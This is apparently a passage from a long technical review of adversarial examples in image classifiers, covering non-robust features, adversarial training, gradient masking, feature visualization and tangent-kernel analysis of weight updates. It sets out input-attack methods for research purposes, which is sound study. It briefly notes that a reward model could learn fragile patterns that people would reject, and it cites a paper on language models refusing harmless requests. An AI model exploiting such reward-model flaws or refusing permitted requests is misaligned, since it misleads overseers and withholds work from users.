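In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how far real networks extend their classes beyond natural images. They considered, for example, all the images to which a network gives at least a 90% probability of being a cat. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient to raise the probability of "cat" until it passed 90%. This is an input attack with no limit on how much the image can change, repeated from up to a million starting points.

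They then estimated the number of dimensions that the samples fill. One measure, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, it equals

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbors and gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

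| Network and images | Pixel values | Participation ratio of the network's class | Participation ratio of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP, which matches images to text | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 |

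The neighbor measure gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters produced a set as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". Nearly all samples from ordinary networks look like noise to a person.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills much of the space of possible images, so every image lies near every class. In a simplified model with 3,072 pixel values, they replaced the set with an ellipsoid. As they gave the ellipsoid more dimensions, the average squared distance to it from a random image fell from about 500 to about 50. The squared distance between two random images is about 512.

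Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had classes with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those classes. Nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. In the most robust networks, a few classes with a participation ratio (a measure of effective dimension) of roughly 80 to 140 produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. A network that resisted attacks on 43% of test images still produced only noise, and its classes had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000.

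The correlation does not show that the high dimension causes the vulnerability. Each search starts from fresh noise and stops at the first image that passes the threshold. If a network needs only a small change to reach 90%, the samples will be nearly as varied as the noise they started from, so the participation ratio partly measures how small a change the network needs, which is what it is supposed to explain. The recognizable animals are stronger evidence, because they show that robust training can also change what an unrestricted search finds.

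### How close to inevitable are adversarial inputs?

Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary, and a small change can always push a nearby input across it. It is harder to establish whether typical inputs must lie that close to a boundary. Existing proofs show that they must for every classifier, but these proofs assume either widely spread classes or an error rate above zero on special data. Nobody has established the corresponding limit for natural photographs.

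Adversarial inputs are close to inevitable in practice for networks trained in the ordinary way. The theorems cover only simplified cases, but the attacks also work on full-sized networks. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that labeled 94.8% of test images correctly, but none when an attack could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. Under the same attack limit, one of the most robust networks in their study still classified 71% of the images correctly. Adversarial training can thus remove much of the vulnerability, though no method has yet removed it all. Some of the steep slopes that attackers use may also come from non-robust features, which help the network classify ordinary images.

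## Do input attacks exploit noise or patterns the network has learned?

The high-dimensional account explains how many tiny changes can add up, but not what the changes contain. They look like noise to a person, and they might be noise, meaning accidents of one network's weights that are unrelated to what the picture shows. Or they might be faint patterns that the network learned because they help predict the right label in ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many attacks exploit real patterns, and designed an experiment to test this.

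### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal is. Let the label y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful, but its average does not stay above zero under attack.

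Suppose cats and dogs differ in two measurements that vary independently along bell curves. "Outline" averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. "Texture" averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier using either measurement alone can identify 84% of the animals, and one using the best combination of the two can identify 92%. An attacker who can shift a measurement by 0.2 lowers the accuracy from outline alone to 79% and from texture alone to 16%.

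Ordinary training counts only errors on unaltered images, so nothing in it favors outline over texture. The best linear rule weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives outline a weight of 1 and texture 10.

### The relabeling experiment

If attacks exploit useful patterns, a network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

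1. They trained an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and used projected gradient descent to make the network give that answer. The Euclidean budget was 0.5, an average change of about 2 per color value on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. They replaced the image's correct label with the target class.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered images and labels.
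5. They tested the new network on clean photographs with the correct labels.

They chose the target either at random or as the next class on a fixed list. They also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet that sorts photographs into nine kinds of animal.

| Training images and labels | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
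| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The strongest evidence is in the last row. In the CIFAR-10 version, every cat gets the label "deer" and every bird gets the label "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would call a clean photograph of a cat a deer and score close to zero, while guessing would score 10%. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned about cats from faint patterns that the attack had added to pictures of birds.

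The result also suggests that an attack on one network often fools another because networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Objections and replies

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several responses published in the online journal Distill, tested whether the attack also adds a little of the target's visible appearance. With random targets, an animal's shape starts out unrelated to its new label, so making the images labeled "cat" look even slightly more like cats creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy, so visible features may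 account for a good part of the 63.3%. On the next-class images it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because the visible shape consistently points to the wrong label and the attack's changes are too small to reverse that.

A different objection is that the perturbations may be unnecessary. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labeled them with its wrong answers, leaving the images unaltered. A new network trained only on these errors classified 49.7% of clean test images correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the second network partly copies the first. Even a new network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit-reading network had labeled could read digits with 91% accuracy.

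Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the second network learns features from the first. If the first network labels green pictures as frogs, the second learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. Copying errors caused by noise would not help the second network classify new photographs.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced errors of that kind by searching for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. The attacks succeeded on 98.6% of images but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Attacks made with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the next-class experiment with his attacks, the new network classified 2.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 23.7% for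 ordinary attacks under the same budget.

Nakkiran also built a task in which, he argues, no non-robust features exist. A network has to tell black images (pixel value −1) from white ones (1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule would withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it fitted even the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

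Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had claimed only that removing accidental flaws would not be enough, not that all adversarial inputs use real features. They added that Nakkiran's attacks support their account of why attacks transfer, since the ones without useful features fooled hardly any other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

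Researchers still disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of recognizable things, such as a cat's whiskers, which predict the class well and are easy to alter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard, under which a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from truly useful features alone. Under either view, the next-class result still shows that standard attacks alter patterns that help classify real photographs, but it does not measure how much of an attack's effect comes from those patterns.

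### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the nested problem that Mądry and colleagues describe, gives the network a reason to avoid non-robust features. In symbols:

minimize over w: average over examples of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

For each batch of images, the trainer freezes the weights and runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on the images. The trainer then freezes the altered images and takes one step on the weights to lower the loss on the correct labels. Because the weights have changed, the trainer computes new attacks for the next batch. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps, so each weight update took roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

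In robust training, relying on a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the loss, so the network learns to rely on it less. Ilyas and colleagues solved the case of two classes with bell-shaped distributions and found that robust training acts as if each measurement varied more than it does. For one attack strength, their formula raises the variance of outline from 1 to about 1.46 and that of texture from 0.01 to about 0.31. The weight on texture drops from ten times the weight on outline to about half of it.

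| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under an attack of Euclidean length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outline alone | 84% | 79% |
| Texture alone | 84% | 16% |
| Both, ordinary training | 92% | 50% |
| Both, adversarial training | 85% | 80% |

Real networks show the same trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a network that Ilyas and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 95.3% of clean images correctly, but none under attack with a budget of 0.5. With adversarial training, accuracy was 90.8% on clean images and 70.9% under the same attack.

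They then used the robust network to filter the training data. Starting from an unrelated photograph, they adjusted its pixels until the robust network's internal representation matched that of a training image, then gave the result that image's label. The new pictures mainly contained features that the robust network uses. A network trained on them normally, without attacks, had 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% under attack with a budget of 0.25. A network trained on the original photographs had 4.5% accuracy under that attack. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the number of pixels or the training method.

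### Robustness or hidden gradients?

A defense can also defeat an attack by making the gradient a poor guide to the network's errors without removing them. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label for each photograph, choosing at random half the time, and training makes the guess more likely if it is right. The reward comes from the correct label, not from a learned reward model. On average, each image pushes the weights in the same direction as in ordinary training, but with more noise.

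A six-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent rose from 5% to 56%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.7% to 88.5%. Its gradient during the attack was about a sixth as long as an ordinary network's. Successive attack gradients also tended to point in slightly opposing directions, whereas the ordinary network's mostly pointed the same way.

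The gain nearly vanished when Zou and colleagues tried other attacks, including those in AutoAttack, a standard collection. AutoAttack's improved version of projected gradient descent left the network with 16.7% accuracy, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary network. Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and needs no gradient, left the network with 12.0% and the ordinary one with 11.6%. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network cut the other network's accuracy to 8.3%.

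Hidden gradients would produce these same results, and Zou and colleagues conclude that the vulnerable regions remain and are only harder to find by following the gradient. Their combination of reinforcement learning with adversarial training is more promising. It kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. Square Attack uses no gradients, so hidden gradients cannot directly explain this advantage. Zou and colleagues did not try attacks designed specifically for the combined method.

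Robust classification is still far from solved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.3% when an attack can change pixel values by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The most robust ImageNet network classifies 78.8% of clean images correctly, and 62.1% under attack with changes of up to 4. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% on clean ImageNet images. As of July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

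### Why robust gradients resemble objects

Displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's input gradient looks like static, whereas an adversarially trained network's often resembles parts of the object. The cat-and-dog example suggests why. The average dog and the average cat differ almost entirely in outline, and the gradient of a linear rule is its list of weights. The ordinary rule's gradient is 79 degrees from the direction that leads from the average dog to the average cat, while the adversarially trained rule's is about 20 degrees from it. To raise the adversarially trained rule's "cat" score, an attacker therefore mostly has to make the animal more cat-shaped.

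Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for classes with bell-shaped distributions, but photographs are much more complicated. The explanation still predicts that an attack on a robust network should change what people see, and researchers can test this on people.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this in the experiment that Davis's essay discusses. The 119 participants chose one of nine kinds of animal for each picture. The researchers altered the pictures using either an ordinary network or networks adversarially trained with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. At an attack budget of 30, changes made using the network trained with a budget of 3 led people to name a different animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11%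 for guessing.

Changes of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, did not work either. A Euclidean change of 30 in these pictures is an average of about 20 per color value on the 0-to-255 scale, far larger than the changes that fool ordinary networks. People also needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did.

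What robust networks learn overlaps only partly with human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for object-like pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. They asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks tested agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority choice among other people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

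The average had to be 50%, because a person who agrees with one network disagrees with the other. One of the four networks could still have matched people clearly better than the others, but none did. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Robust training therefore moves a network's features closer to the ones people use, but its categories still differ from people's.

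### What weight training has already learned

In the cat-and-dog example, the average cat gets half its score from outline and half from texture. The best attack of length 0.2 on the ordinary rule moves texture by 0.199 and outline by only 0.02. This changes texture's contribution from 1 to about −1 and leaves outline's at 0.98. The attack singles out the measurement that training weighted heavily and reverses it. A longer attack also exaggerates it. At length 1, the cat's texture ends up about eight standard deviations beyond the average dog's, a value that essentially no real animal would have.

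Weight training is therefore less conservative than its results on ordinary data suggest. It has already used fragile patterns to lower the loss. These patterns do no harm on ordinary data because they agree with the features people care about, but the input search finds cases where the two disagree. A reward model could acquire the same weakness, since any pattern that predicts people's choices in its training data lowers its loss, even one people would reject as a reason for choosing.

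Nakkiran's attacks are an exception, because they exploit accidents that did not help the network classify anything. A second network trained from a different random start could help detect these attacks, since it would probably not share the accidents. It would be less useful for detecting attacks on fragile patterns, because it would probably learn many of the same patterns from the same data.

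## What does an input search find when it is held to realistic images?

Soares's remark about the maximally face-like image describes a search that researchers run routinely. To learn what a part of an image network responds to, they look for the image that activates it most. They call this method activation maximization and the resulting images feature visualizations. An unrestricted search produces noise, so researchers restricted it to get images that people could interpret. Their results come close to a controlled comparison, because the network and the part under study stay the same while the permitted images change.

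### Activation maximization

Between the pixels and the final answer, a network computes many intermediate numbers. Each comes from a unit, and the number it gives for an image x is its activation, a(x). Activation maximization starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the pixels along the gradient, with step size η:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The unit can lie deep inside the network or be the final score for a class such as "bell pepper". Unlike the attack on the pig, the search has no perturbation budget. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows a result that looks like static to a person but that the network classifies as a bell pepper.

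### Where the noise comes from

The static consists of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness alternates over a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that these patterns dominated the image even with a carefully tuned step size. If the search ran long enough, some of the real features the unit detects usually appeared too. Noise is therefore not the only way to raise the activation, but following the gradient tends to produce it.

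The network's design partly explains the noise. Many networks shrink the image between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighboring values. Backpropagation through these layers gives some pixels larger gradients than their neighbors, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues consider this effect important but say they do not fully understand the noise.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) suggests a second cause, which comes from training. A network's first layer contains detectors for broad edges and for fine stripes. On photographs, the five detectors for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest had 5.4. To use both kinds of information, the next layer may need larger weights on the fine detectors. If those weights fully made up for the difference,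 a given change in a fine detector would affect the next layer about 17 times as much as the same change in a broad one. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would push the pixels toward fine stripes.

Yosinski and colleagues call this a tentative hypothesis. If it is right, large weights that do no harm on photographs, where strong fine stripes are rare, become easy to exploit once the search can produce any image. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that unrestricted searches still often produce high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples.

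### Penalties and random shifts

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) for unnatural images:

maximize over x: a(x) − R(x)

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Yosinski and colleagues made small corrections to the image during the search instead of using a formula for the penalty R. They shrank all the pixel values slightly, blurred the image, and set pixels to zero if they were faint or contributed little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings for these corrections and kept four.

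The resulting pictures did not look like photographs, but Yosinski and colleagues could guess the class from a set of them in nearly every case. Some beetles had connected structure more than 100 pixels long. Yosinski and colleagues suggested that the restrictions in earlier searches had been too weak. Many researchers had instead thought that classifiers learn only telltale details, such as a jaguar's spots, and ignore the rest of the animal. Because Yosinski and colleagues chose their settings by looking at the pictures, the experiment shows that recognizable images with high activation exist, but not how often a restricted search would find one.

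Another remedy transforms the image at random before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, among other changes. This changes the objective to the image's average score over many altered copies, so a pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place gains little. *SALVE* (2025) still combines random transformations with a total variation penalty.

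### Changing the path

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes, and a Fourier parameterization lets the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues also rescaled the waves so that the fine ones change more slowly. These changes, which mathematicians call preconditioning, alter the path that gradient ascent takes but not which images are available or which image is best.

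Suppose an image has one broad pattern and one fine pattern, and the activation rises by 1 per unit of the broad pattern and by 10 per unit of the fine one. With a step size of 0.1, one step of ordinary gradient ascent changes the broad pattern by 0.1 and the fine one by 1, ten times as much. If the fine pattern is instead written as 0.1u and the search adjusts u, the slope for u is 10 × 0.1 = 1. One step then changes u by 0.1 and the fine pattern by only 0.01, a tenth of the change in the broad pattern.

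Olah and colleagues got much better images this way, and faster. They could not tell whether the method led to different activation peaks or only reached the same ones sooner. The images contained less high-frequency noise even without any other restrictions. But the activation kept rising however long they ran the search, so the search might not have had time to reach the noisy images.

Later work suggests that a better path is not enough. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied the same parameterization to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and the resulting pictures had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. The paper's method, MACO, sets a hard limit on the permitted images by fixing each wave's strength at its average over real photographs. The search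 can adjust only the waves' positions, which determine where the edges fall.

They also measured what each part of the method contributes. In the table, distance is how far the pictures are from real images of the same class, computed from the network's internal activations.

| Search | Random transformations | Distance from real images | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterization | No | 736 | 12.4 |
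| Fourier parameterization | Yes | 673 | 3.2 |
| Fixed wave strengths | No | 707 | 11.7 |
| Fixed wave strengths | Yes | 618 | 5.1 |

Without random transformations, holding the wave strengths fixed changed little. An image can have a photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail and still look unlike anything a camera would record. The transformations made the images more realistic but lowered the class score by more than half. Part of an unrestricted search's high score therefore seems to depend on patterns that small shifts or added noise destroy.

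With transformations included, MACO's pictures also fooled other networks more reliably. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 64% to 96% of the pictures made for one network, compared with 25% to 61% for the Fourier method. This fits the earlier finding that attacks transfer when they use patterns that many networks learn. Fel and colleagues add that adversarially trained networks already show less high-frequency noise.

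### A generator as the limit

A trained image generator offers a much stronger restriction. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image with 154,587 color values. They froze both the generator and the network under study, and searched for a code:

maximize over h: a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖

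The last term keeps the code small, and the search also keeps each number in the code within a range based on real photographs. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce. It also takes a different path, because adjusting one number in the code changes many pixels together. The resulting images included candles, bananas and convertibles that look almost real.

Realism of this kind might come from the generator rather than the network under study. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They made the altered classes by cutting photographs into quarters and rearranging the pieces for one network, swapping color channels for another, and blurring the photographs for the third. With the same generator, the search produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and blurred details for the altered classes,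 but mostly normal objects for the ordinary ones, so the generator did not force every picture to look natural.

This test rules out the simplest version of the worry, but it cannot show that a particular detail in a realistic picture, such as the shine on a pepper, matters to the network. Picture quality also fell when the network had a different design from the one used to train the generator. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune later warned that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading visualizations.

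The remedies differ in what they change:

| Remedy | What it changes | Can the search still reach any image? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | The objective | Yes, but noisy images lose score |
| Random transformations | The objective | Yes, but fragile patterns lose score |
| Fourier parameterization | The path | Yes |
| Fixed wave strengths | The permitted images | No |
| Frozen generator | The permitted images and the path | No |

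### Comparing images at the same activation

A less noisy picture may only be the result of a weaker search, so a fair comparison needs similar activations. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to this. They look for a distribution of images q that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the distribution p of natural images. The solution is

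q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

A larger β gives more weight to activation. The penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model relies on the same measure.

This restriction is soft. Suppose a photograph is a million times as probable as a noisy image under p, but the noisy image's activation is 15 higher. At β = 0.5, the extra activation multiplies the noisy image's relative probability by about 1,800, so the photograph is still about 550 times as likely. At β = 1, the factor is about 3.3 million, so the noisy image is more likely. Only an image with zero probability under p is excluded at every β.

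Zhou and colleagues approximated p with a diffusion model and studied 100 features of DINOv3, a large image network. They tuned each method to activate a feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most. The average activation was 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for the diffusion method. Four people who didn't know which method had made each set of pictures then rated how clearly the set showed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 1.92 for MACO and 2.92 for the diffusion method.

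A third method searched for text prompts for an image generator and scored 1.95, at a slightly lower activation of 15.3. Zhou and colleagues argue that a search through prompts cannot express many features because they are hard to put into words. A realistic generator therefore does not guarantee a clear picture. *VITAL* (2025) instead matches the distribution of a network's internal features to that of real images. People found its pictures easier to interpret than those of earlier methods, though some of the pictures looked like paintings.

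### Does the network treat the pictures like photographs?

A visualization can activate the intended unit while producing unusual activations in the layers before it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the activations that visualizations and photographs cause in each layer of Inception-V1, an older image network. They made the visualizations with the standard method of Olah and colleagues, which combines the Fourier parameterization with random transformations. On their similarity scale, 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 of two photographs of different classes. Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a "cat" visualization was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

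Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to the network to detect whether an image is a visualization, and used it to make the final units' visualizations show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. When they did this to every final unit, accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Visualizations have a general limit even in networks that nobody has tampered with, because two functions can have the same highest and lowest points and differ almost everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing the images that maximize and minimize its activation cannot guarantee even a rough prediction of its activation on another image.

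*Feature Accentuation* (2024) replies that the unusual route is avoidable. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and adds a penalty for moving away from that photograph's activations in an early layer of the network:

maximize over x: a(x) − λ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

Here f(x) is the list of activations in that layer. With a moderate λ, the altered pictures' activations were more like those of the class's photographs than the photographs' activations were like one another. With λ at zero, the pictures drifted toward ordinary visualizations despite starting as photographs. Letting the search move away from the data therefore seems to explain much of the unusual processing as well as the unusual appearance.

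Even if the network processes a picture as it would a natural image, the picture is not necessarily a faithful explanation. When the search raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, it added bus-like features, although the network had detected almost nothing bus-like in the original.

### Realistic pictures can still be exploits

The images seem to look strange mostly because the search can leave the data. Zhou and colleagues found much clearer pictures with nearly the same activation, so an image does not have to be noisy to produce high activation. No study gives the exact share of the strangeness that comes from leaving the data, because methods that restrict the images often also change the objective or the search path. The highest activations also tend to lie outside the data. Geirhos and colleagues report that visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than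 any photograph does, so keeping images realistic also limits the activation the search can reach.

A search restricted to realistic images can still find exploits. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe a search, through a frozen generator, for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees with no birds. They then used an image editor to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still reported a bird. It had learned that branches usually come with birds. Because the network could make the same mistake on an ordinary photograph, this exploit is more relevant to everyday use than static that no camera would record.

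A generator's weights can restrict its outputs in the same way when training adjusts them to raise a score, but the limit is less secure. In the experiments with a frozen generator, the set of possible images stayed fixed throughout the search, whereas training changes the weights and can gradually add images that the generator could not draw at the start.

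## Why does changing the weights for one input change the outputs on others?

A network uses the same weights for every image, so a trainer who adjusts them to correct the answer for the photograph of the pig also changes the answers for cats, trucks and every other kind of picture. An attacker changes only the pixels of the pig photograph, which leaves the network's answers for all other photographs unchanged.

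### The effect of one training step on another input

Take a network with a single output f(x; w) and the squared loss ½(f − y)². Write ∇f(x) for the list of slopes of the output with respect to the weights when the input is x. The gradient of the loss is the error times this list, so a training step on x with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δw = η · (y − f(x)) · ∇f(x)

If the step is small, the output for another input x′ changes by each weight's change times that weight's slope at x′, added up over all the weights:

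Δf(x′) ≈ ∇f(x′) · Δw = η · (y − f(x)) · [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)]

The side effect is therefore the learning rate times the error times the inner product of two lists of slopes. If the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways, the inner product is large and positive, and both outputs move in the same direction. If it is zero, the second output doesn't change, and if it is negative, the second output moves the opposite way. For x itself, the inner product is a sum of squares, so a small step always moves that output toward its target.

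Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave the inner product its usual name, the tangent kernel, and proved that it stays constant during training if the layers are infinitely wide. In real networks it changes as the weights change, but *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning.

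*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the influence of one example on another into the similarity of their slopes, the prediction gap (the error) and a normalization term. Networks with many outputs need the normalization term because their probabilities must add up to 1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, applies the same formula to the first token of a model's reply.

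The formula ignores curvature, but this seems to matter little in practice. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared the actual change in the loss on individual tokens with a straight-line estimate, in language models with 14 million to 472 million weights. After an early stage of training, the correlation between the two was close to 1.

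### Changing one output and no others

In a linear model, the slope for each weight is the matching input value, so the tangent kernel of two inputs is their inner product. The earlier example had weights (1, −2, 3) and a cat at (1, 1, 0.5), whose output of 0.5 was below its target of 1. A step with a learning rate of 0.2 added (0.1, 0.1, 0.05) to the weights. The table adds a similar cat and a dog, and compares that step with a weight change that has the same effect on the first cat and none on the other two.

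| Input | Kernel with the first cat | Output before | After the gradient step | After the isolated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat (1, 1, 0.5) | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Second cat (0.8, 1, 0.6) | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| Dog (−0.5, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | −1.1 | −1.08 | −1.1 |

The isolated change adds about (0.28, 0.80, −1.70) to the weights. Its Euclidean length is 1.89, compared with 0.15 for the gradient step. It has to be this long because it can only use what distinguishes the first cat from the other two inputs, and the cats are nearly alike. The isolated change would also lower the output on a third cat at (0.7, 1, 0.7) from 0.8 to 0.6, while the gradient step would raise it to about 1.0.

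Gradient descent doesn't favor weight changes that affect only the first cat's output. For a small improvement on the first cat, the gradient gives the shortest weight change that achieves it, and the first cat's loss doesn't depend on the output for the second. The second cat usually has the same label, so the side effect improves that output too.

If someone labels the first cat a dog by mistake, steps on the first cat lower both cats' outputs and steps on the second raise both, so most of the movement cancels. The weights still drift slowly toward values that separate the two. With the numbers above, training on both cats corrects an error they share about 200 times as fast as an error in the difference between their outputs. Gradient descent can eventually treat an input as a special case, but only if the other examples rule out easier ways to lower the loss.

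A deep network can make such exceptions with units that respond only very close to one input. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) use this idea in a proof, adding narrow spikes to a small network so that it fits corrupted labels and remains accurate almost everywhere else. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but Madhow and Wang do not expect trained networks to contain these spikes.

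Similarity as measured by the kernel can also differ from similarity as judged by a person. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, trained networks on single new examples and measured how the outputs on other inputs changed. Ideally, the influence would fade as the examples became less related in meaning, but it did not do so reliably in simple image networks or in a modern language model.

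### Counting weights and pixels

Weight training has less freedom per image than an input attack, even though a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25.6 million weights, 170 times the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph. But one set of weights has to fit all of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, which leaves about 20 weights per image. An attacker can use all 150,528 pixel values to change the answer for one image.

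Twenty weights per image are still enough to change the output on one image without changing it on the others. To first order, keeping one score fixed on every other training image puts about 1.28 million linear conditions on the weight change, and 25.6 million weights are usually more than enough to satisfy them. Keeping all 1,000 class scores fixed on every image would impose 1.28 billion conditions, which is generally too many, but an exploit would not need to keep every score exactly fixed.

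*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) shows that ResNet-50 can also memorize a set of pure noise images as large as ImageNet. The network therefore has enough weights to treat every image as a special case. If it doesn't do this with real photographs, the reason must be how training selects among the weight settings that fit the data, not a shortage of weights.

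### What the examples in a batch share

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that gradient descent finds general patterns because each step averages the gradients of many examples. Suppose that each of two examples, a and b, has a gradient with one part of its own and one part that both share. Their sum is

(a's own part) + 2 × (shared part) + (b's own part)

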